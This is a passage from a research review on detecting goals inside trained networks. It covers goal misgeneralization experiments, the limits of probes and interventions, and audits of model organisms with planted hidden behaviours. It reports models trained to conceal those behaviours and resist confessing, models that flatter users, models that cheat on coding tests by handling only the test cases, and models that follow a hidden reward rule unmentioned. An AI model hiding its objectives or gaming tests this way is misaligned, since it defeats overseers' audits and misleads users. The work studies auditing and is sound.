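Philosophers also disagree about the best evidence for what a model desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede quote them as saying that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans, but "perfect internal access". Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out a model's desires. A probe that seems to detect whether a model treats a statement as true might instead detect whether experts widely believe the statement, because the two labels agree on most of the data. Friedman and Duede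 want researchers to vary the circumstances and watch what the model does.

They also list features that philosophers associate with desire, and one of these suggests a good test for the robot. Someone who wants a thing tends to notice information that bears on whether they have it. An auditor could tell the robot where the charger is and check whether this affects anything inside the network. If the robot wants the charger, there should be an effect even before it moves, but there should be none if it wants only the wall.

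### Whether there is a fact to find

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard think the search for the right reading is misguided. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reveals only how well a formal model fits the system. Several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

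One of their arguments is that any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding another condition. When a mouse runs through a maze and eats some cheese, its goal might have been that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the robot's goal could be to reach the charger, to reach this particular charger, or to reach it before the battery runs low.

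This shows that there are always more rival objectives, but some fact could still separate them. For example, someone could offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first and see if it still runs. Many of the finer distinctions make no difference to what the mouse would do, so an auditor can ignore them. Some questions fall in between, such as whether a mouse that wants cheese only with olives wants cheese. The vagueness seems to lie in the word "want", and one can describe what the mouse will do without resolving it.

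Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals are multiply realisable, meaning that different systems can pursue the same goal with entirely different internals. Two chess programs, for example, can both play to win without sharing any code. A probe that recognises cheese-seeking in one network may therefore fail in another. This is a practical problem for building a general goal detector, but it doesn't follow that either network lacks a goal.

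Their third argument is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star may not know that it is Venus. Chalmers accepts that content may depend on the environment, but thinks interpreters can include facts about the environment or fall back on a description such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. The description is usually more useful to an auditor. An auditor who describes the mouse's goal as "the yellow thing" rather than "cheese" can predict that the mouse will run to a lemon.

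Rajcic and Søgaard support their view with their experiment on linear networks. Each network's task was to separate two clouds of points, and the clouds differed between tasks. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could identify a network's task from its raw weights. They acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain this failure, but conclude that most pairs of goals can't be told apart.

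That conclusion goes beyond the result. Many different sets of weights may perform the same task, or one line may happen to separate both pairs of clouds, so that every network can do both tasks. The second case would be much like the charger and the wall, and the remedy would be to test points that the two tasks classify differently. The experiment also doesn't test the method it is meant to challenge, since the earlier work criticised in the paper trained its probes on activations, not weights.

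The linear networks also only sorted points, whereas an agent can run into an obstacle and try another route. People attribute goals to agents in large part because of this persistence. Sorting points gave the networks no opportunity to persist, so their weights could hardly contain a mechanism for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice that better supports their doubts. It found neurons that track how far an animal has progressed through a task, rather than what it is trying to reach. The robot's value unit could work the same way, with 0.2 meaning "just started" and 1.0 meaning "finished". An auditor who looked for a representation of the charger or the wall would then find neither, even though the robot reached both every time.

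Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers run AI systems in realistic simulations and observe how their behaviour develops, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They acknowledge the objection that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation may not match later conditions. They also accept goals as a practical shorthand if researchers are open about their assumptions. An auditor could accept much of this and still examine the model's internals, because tracing how the value unit works helps predict what the robot will do, even if nobody calls the result a goal.

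### A settled goal and unsettled behaviour

An auditor might hope that the right theory of content would settle what the robot will do. Suppose the charger is in cell 2 and the cell-number robot starts in cell 3. It drives east, away from the charger. The theories describe this as follows:

| What fixes the goal | The robot's goal | Driving east is |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward was for | The charger | A mistake |
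| What the network brings about | The wall | A success |
| The best explanation, if the robot can see the charger | The wall | A success |
| The best explanation, if it can't | No definite answer | Either |
| Nothing | None | Neither |

The robot goes east in every row, so the choice of theory changes only whether its behaviour counts as a mistake. Similarly, the frog swallows the lead whether its cells represent food or small dark things.

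To solve Fodor's problem, a theory has to allow for mistakes, since a state that can never be wrong doesn't represent anything in particular. But such a theory also allows a system to have the right goal and do the wrong thing. An auditor who relied on the training record could report, correctly by that theory, that the robot's goal was the charger. The report would be no use to someone who had moved the charger and expected the robot to follow it. A similar report would be no use for a medical AI whose goal was patients' health but which had learned the wrong model of how a second drug affects them.

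The content of a goal can still matter. If a robot's goal is to reach the charger and it has the wrong location, better information should fix the problem, whereas a robot whose goal is to reach the wall needs retraining. The two may also behave differently after reaching the wall and finding no power there. The robot seeking the charger should search elsewhere if its sensors work, while the one seeking the wall should stay where it is.

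An auditor can therefore check whether the robot treats the outcome as a mistake, meaning that it detects the failure and corrects it. The cell-number robot would fail this test because it cannot detect that the charger is missing. It would sit at the wall until its battery ran out, even if its training history made the charger its goal. If a robot passed, the auditor could have some confidence in it in new corridors, since it could recover from a wrong turn that nobody had foreseen. But this is reassuring only where a wrong turn does little harm, because the robot has to make the mistake before it can correct it.

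## Experiments that looked for goals inside trained networks

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that had the same problem as the corridor robot. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still avoided the monsters, but they usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

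An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only moved or jumped to the right. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and at not getting stuck, which could explain the whole difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

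Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. A small change to the training levels can therefore fix the problem if the engineer has already thought of the right rival objective.

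Armstrong and colleagues tried to find rival objectives automatically. Their company's algorithm compared the training levels with images from levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards in the new levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin function. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The algorithm is proprietary and the game had two obvious rival objectives, so it is hard to know how well the method would work with more of them.

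### An agent whose values and actions disagree

The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic is their closest equivalent to the corridor robot's value unit. Langosco and colleagues fed it 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Considered on its own, the critic seems to assign high value to the end wall.

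The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

| Objective | If the coin is in the middle of the level | If the end wall is permeable |
|---|---|---|
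| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |
| What the agents did | Usually ran past the coin | Went through the wall |

An auditor who took the critic's peak as the agent's goal would have correctly ruled out the coin but wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The corridor robot uses its value unit to choose its actions, but the CoinRun actor chooses moves without using the critic's output. An auditor therefore has to show that a value estimate controls the agent's actions before treating it as the agent's goal. These tests also can't distinguish "move right" from "get away from the starting point", because the character always starts at the far left and both goals lead to the same moves.

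### The same training with a different seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that its goal was colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze and testing which object they went to. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

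Most of the first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents' goal were "yellow", a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive images, which is as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line on a black background, so the gem is the only target it can detect, while an agent that relies on the green channel can detect both. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split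 roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The agents' choices in this test accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line.

The agents' goal was therefore often something like "bright in the green channel" rather than "yellow" or "line", a goal no one had set out to test. The result also limits what auditors can infer about one network from another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at mazes. An auditor who examined 100 of those agents would probably have missed it.

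### Editing the cheese

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside such an agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

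Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two routes. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner or near the square where the routes divided. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as path length, although an efficient maze-solver would use only path length.

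This network's goal switches with the layout of the maze, like the contrived objective "be near the charger if it is in cell 5, and otherwise be near the west wall". An auditor who rejected every switching objective as unnatural would have been wrong about this network's goal.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's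 location.

They also set one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. A mouse that avoided cheese would have moved away from that spot, so this edit distinguishes "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", which Colognese's probes could not do.

Editing the channels only partly controlled where the network went. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of taking the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also track cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. On average across every square of 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action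 probabilities by only 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Mini and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese.

It is also unclear whether the channels represent a goal or a belief. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse ignore the cheese, often exactly as if the cheese had been hidden, but adding it had no effect. If the vector set how strongly the network pursues cheese, it should work in both directions, so it looks more like a record of where the cheese is. The rest of the network then steers the mouse towards that place, so the record is still a variable that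 specifies a target.

The edits can't show what else would activate the channels. Setting an activation by hand bypasses the part of the network that recognises cheese, so the mouse would respond the same way whether its goal was "go to the cheese" or "go to anything of that colour". The experiments with coloured lines make the second goal a serious possibility. Auditors could test it by putting other objects in the maze and watching both the channels and the mouse.

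### Sub-goals in a survival game

Mini and colleagues knew what to look for, since the maze contained one piece of cheese. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush used a richer setting, a two-dimensional game called Craftax that is similar to Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters to earn achievements, so an agent might well keep track of what it is currently trying to do. Bush trained an agent with about 5 million weights for a billion steps.

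Linear probes on the agent's activity accurately predicted its likely sub-goals, but probes given only the raw observation were just as accurate. For example, a player who has no wood and is standing beside a tree will probably collect wood next. Bush also tried to steer the agent towards other goals using the probes' directions, but failed.

Bush concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The tie between the probes is weak evidence for this. If an agent infers its sub-goal from its current observation, the sub-goal contains no information that the observation lacks, so both probes should do well whenever the sub-goal is obvious. The failure to steer is stronger evidence, but only against goals represented in the form that linear probes look for.

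Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers couldn't identify from raw weights which task a linear network had learned, but Bush could then compare one agent's weights before and after a change of goal. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original to do the new task as well as the retrained copy.

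These could be "goal weights", which rate actions by how well they serve a goal, or the graft might just strengthen a reflex, such as attacking any cow in view. Bush calls the results inconclusive but leans towards the reflex explanation, partly because different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights, with no common slot for inserting any target. The number of weights is small partly because the extra training penalised changes to the weights, which encourages a few concentrated changes.

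An agent with the goal of attacking cows and an agent with only a reflex to attack them would behave the same way when a cow is nearby. They would behave differently if the only cow were across a river and they had to gather stone and build a bridge to reach it. Without a test like that, grafting shows how little it takes to give an agent a new pursuit, but not what the agent was pursuing before the graft, which an auditor needs to know.

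### A language model with a map and a weakness for keys

A language model is usually given its task in words, so researchers at least know which goal it is supposed to have. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model received the whole grid as text before each move.

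To recover the model's map, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in a square from the model's activity and the square's coordinates. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. Walls were blurry in the recovered maps, but the predicted positions of the model and the goal were on average within two squares of the true ones, even on the largest grids.

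The decoded map can help distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a mistake about where things are. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's errors. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The figure was 88.4 per cent for fairly open grids and 37.4 per cent for the most maze-like ones. The researchers infer that a poor map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, caused a substantial share of the model's failures.

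That inference depends on the decoded map matching the model's own. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5 per cent were right on the decoded map. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so the probe must have introduced some of the map's errors. Some of the 57.9 per cent may also be luck, because with only four possible moves, a move that is wrong on one grid will often be right on another. Checking the model's wrong moves against maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how much luck contributes.

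Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model had a second objective alongside the stated one. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

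"Reach the goal" and "reach the goal and collect keys" lead to the same moves when the grid has a door, but can lead to different moves when it doesn't. The second objective fits the model's behavior better, but the preference for keys is weak, since 97.2 per cent of the model's moves in the grids without a door were still optimal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw a stronger preference for keys in agents that earned rewards for opening chests with them. The agents were trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they were tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

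Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. They made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different position, so that each grid called for a different move. They then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only when they copied the activity at the grid text or just before the model's answer. When both grids called for the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure didn't simply disrupt the model.

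The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers. But copying all the layers at the grid text is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying them just before the answer is nearly the same as copying the answer, so neither reveals much about how the model represents its goal.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Arghal and colleagues could decode the goal's position from a single layer, but changing a single layer had no effect. Results like this are common, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

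Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe can read from the language model Gemma-2-9B with what affects the model's answers. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and used an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features, to get 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

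Removing features that ranked highly both for their effect on the model's answers and for their importance to the probe changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The gap between the first two groups is partly expected, because the shared features were chosen in part for their effect on answers. It also narrowed, to 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features, when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. A more worrying result for an auditor is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did, while changing fewer answers. An auditor relying on the probe could therefore see a large change in its reading with little change in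 the model's behaviour.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, activity at the objects' positions influenced the final count even though probes could barely decode the count there. In the last layers, probes decoded the count easily from those positions, but the activity there no longer influenced the answer. Anyone using probes to find the activity behind the answer would have picked the wrong layers, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks a goal.

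The gap between what can be read from a model and what influences its output also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models represent which broader category a word belongs to. The category could be read from all four models. In two Llama models, the directions in activity used to read it also had a fairly strong influence on the next word, but in Qwen3 14B their influence was often weak. Even if a probe finds directions that influence one model's output, an auditor can't assume that it will find such directions in another model.

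### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Interventions are the usual remedy, but several incompatible explanations can pass the same intervention tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, so it output 1 when exactly one input was 1.

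They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In "where-then-what", they first found a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest, and then worked out which logical step each of its neurons performs. In "what-then-where", they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as they would if the network were running that algorithm.

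The circuit-first strategy yielded 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. The algorithm-first strategy yielded 159 perfect matches from only two candidate algorithms, with some for each. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation.

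Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of valid circuits, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But scale alone didn't remove the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, just the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks they are has to show why.

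Some of these rivals are harmless. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 suitable formulas on another XOR network, and interventions ruled out all but four. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula in different notation.

Other rivals arise in the same way as the charger and the wall. In one circuit, a neuron P can be read as "on unless both inputs are on", and a neuron Q as "on only if neither input is on". A third neuron that receives signals from both can be read as "on if P or Q is on" or as a copy of P. The two readings differ only when Q is on and P is off. No input can produce that combination, because Q is on only when both inputs are off, and P is also on then.

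A researcher can still produce the missing combination by setting P and Q by hand, and the third neuron's response would show which reading is better. Changing P or Q to give a familiar combination would show nothing, since both readings predict the same response. Likewise, raising one of the corridor robot's values doesn't show whether the value unit tracks the charger or the wall. An intervention has to change something for which the two readings predict different responses, such as the robot's information about where the charger is. The choice of reading hardly matters for the XOR network, because the missing combination will never occur in use, but it matters for the robot because somebody may well move the charger.

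Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network well enough, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. They doubt that simplicity can settle which explanation to choose, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. An auditor can accept several explanations as long as they also predict the same behavior in the situations where people will use the model.

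### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to this result by asking an easier question, whether two networks work in the same way, without trying to identify how they work. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time.

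They tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method also worked on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task with different circuits.

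An auditor might use such a method to compare a new model with reference models whose goals are known. The result would then depend heavily on the choice of inputs. The method counts two sets of internal states as similar if a linear formula converts one into the other. With the charger in cell 5, the distance from cell i to the charger is 5 − i, which is linear in i. A robot that tracks its cell number and one that tracks its distance to the charger could therefore look the same in every training corridor. But with the charger in cell 2, the distances from cells 1 to 5 are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no linear formula produces these from the cell numbers.

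## What audits with access to internals have found

The researchers who tested CoinRun agents had two or three goals in mind, but an auditor of a commercial language model has no such list. Nobody can check the auditor's report either, because nobody knows what the model's goals are. Researchers therefore practise on models they have trained to behave in some odd or harmful way. They give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, then compare the auditor's report with their original description of it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

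Marks and colleagues ran this audit as a game for teams of people, and three of the four teams found the hidden objective. But people can play only once, since they know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which can repeat the audit many times with no memory of the answer.

### Ten guesses at a planted behaviour

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of one Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter the user or promote themselves in most conversations. Others behave oddly only in certain settings, for example by favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or by giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers trained all of them not to confess,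 and trained half more thoroughly.

The auditor, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, could chat with the model and in most runs had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. Another language model compared the guesses with the planted description, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched it. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

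| Auditor's tools | Models audited | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | All | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | All | 58.0% |
| Chat only | Trained on documents, less thoroughly against confessing | 40.2% |
| Chat and a white-box tool (average of five) | Trained on documents, less thoroughly against confessing | 46.9% |
| Average over all tools | Trained on conversations, more thoroughly against confessing | 22.2% |

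The scoring is generous because an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores as well as an agent that is confident in the right answer. Outside a benchmark, nobody would grade the guesses, so the auditor would have to test all ten.

With the best black-box tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Without the helper, the technique did no better than chat, partly because agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

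White-box tools helped only with some models. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, added a direction to its activations and cut the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up the false leads.

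White-box tools made a large difference to some audits. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Agents with chat alone identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, they identified it in 8. An activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity, raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. But a feature for AI regulation doesn't show which side a model takes, so the agents had to ask the model about policy.

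In other audits, the agents had the relevant evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misread black-box evidence, such as when they read summaries that described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation and concluded that it was sycophantic.

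### When a model gives itself away

Black-box audits may succeed largely because models write down what they are doing. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a smaller Llama model that answered medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They varied the training and audited the 163 resulting models that showed their bias strongly enough, though these models cover only three behaviours.

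The training covered which answer the models chose and not how they explained it, so any reasoning a model wrote out came from its earlier training. The auditing agent saw ten of the model's answers in cases where the bias applied, and could then question the model. A language model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model openly used the bias in its written reasoning when it gave a biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since agents found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Even so, it suggests that black-box auditing would do badly on a model that acts on a bias without mentioning it.

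White-box tools didn't reliably make up for this. All three that Wang and colleagues tried helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest to find, but steering towards honesty made audits of the age bias worse. The readings also varied between models with the same bias. On one question, two models chose the biased answer for an Asian patient. A tool that translates internal activity into words returned "minimal" and "minimizing" for one model, along with words for the patient's race. For the other, it returned only words for race, which would fit a bias towards high doses equally well.

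These differences depended partly on how well each model had kept its original abilities. Among 19 models from an earlier collection, those that kept more general knowledge revealed more about their planted behaviour to a simple white-box tool, with a correlation of 0.76. The pattern was less consistent in the medical models. Race-bias models with better medical accuracy revealed more, but gender-bias models that were better at conversation revealed less. It is therefore hard to say what a success rate on planted flaws implies for a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a single behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a network, so a flaw that arose more diffusely in ordinary training might be harder to find.

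### Turning activity into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activity in sentences, whereas most white-box tools produce lists of features or words that an auditor has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two extra copies of the model they were studying. The verbalizer receives the model's activity at a single word and layer and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the original activity.

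Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activity,

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

where h is the original activity, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. The reconstructor learns to predict h from z, and the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the match. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

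1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activity. Guessing the average every time would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces biases they can't identify. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

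However, the loss can't distinguish between rival objectives that always go together. Suppose somebody trained a verbalizer on the corridor robot's activity, with the charger always in cell 5. "Close to the charger" and "close to the east wall" would work equally well for reconstructing the activity, so they would get the same reward. Which one the verbalizer wrote would depend on its earlier training. And since the reconstruction misses between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance, the description might omit a fine distinction between two goals.

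### Right about themes, unreliable about details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims in the descriptions against the passage the model was reading. Claims about the passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or supposed quotations. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the passage never named. Most of the false claims were related to the passage, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But false claims didn't become rarer as training went on.

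This is a serious weakness when the aim is to identify a goal, because rival objectives often share a theme and differ in a detail. For example, the theme might be that the robot is heading for something at the east end of the corridor, and the detail might be whether that thing is the charger or the wall. Repetition wouldn't help much, since a verbalizer with a habit of writing "charger" would write it at every step. The check also covered only claims about the passage, and nobody can look up a claim about the model's own aims in the same way.

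Activation oracles have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one attributed the model's answer to how memorable a brand name was, which was irrelevant. The narrow set of training questions probably made both faults worse.

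An oracle asked whether the charger is the robot's goal could also produce a plausible answer from the question alone. A verbalizer mentioning the charger without being asked about it is somewhat better evidence, though it still needs checking.

### Replacing "reward" with "penalty"

The reconstructor lets researchers intervene on a model by editing text. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt (background instructions that come before the user's message) containing a rule that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the rule, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the verbalizer's descriptions.

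The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activity at the end of the rule. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activity at that one point. The model still answered with a number every time, but it gave odd numbers much more often, and the change was larger than with a random direction.

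In an earlier experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme the model chose for a poem, but the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. That explanation doesn't work here, because the edit from "reward" to "penalty" didn't mention odd numbers. The description therefore seems to have captured something the model was using. However, how often the model gives even numbers depends on the size of the reward and on technical settings, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

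The edit also changed the model's belief about the rule, so its goal remains uncertain. A model whose goal is reward would switch to odd numbers once it believed even ones were penalised. So would a model whose goal is to please the writer of the system prompt, if it treats the rule as evidence of the writer's wishes. One could distinguish the two by leaving out the edit and adding a note in which the writer explains that the rule is a mistake, that it can't be changed for now, and that odd numbers would be welcome. The model whose goal is reward should still give even numbers.

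### Knowing about a bias and acting on it

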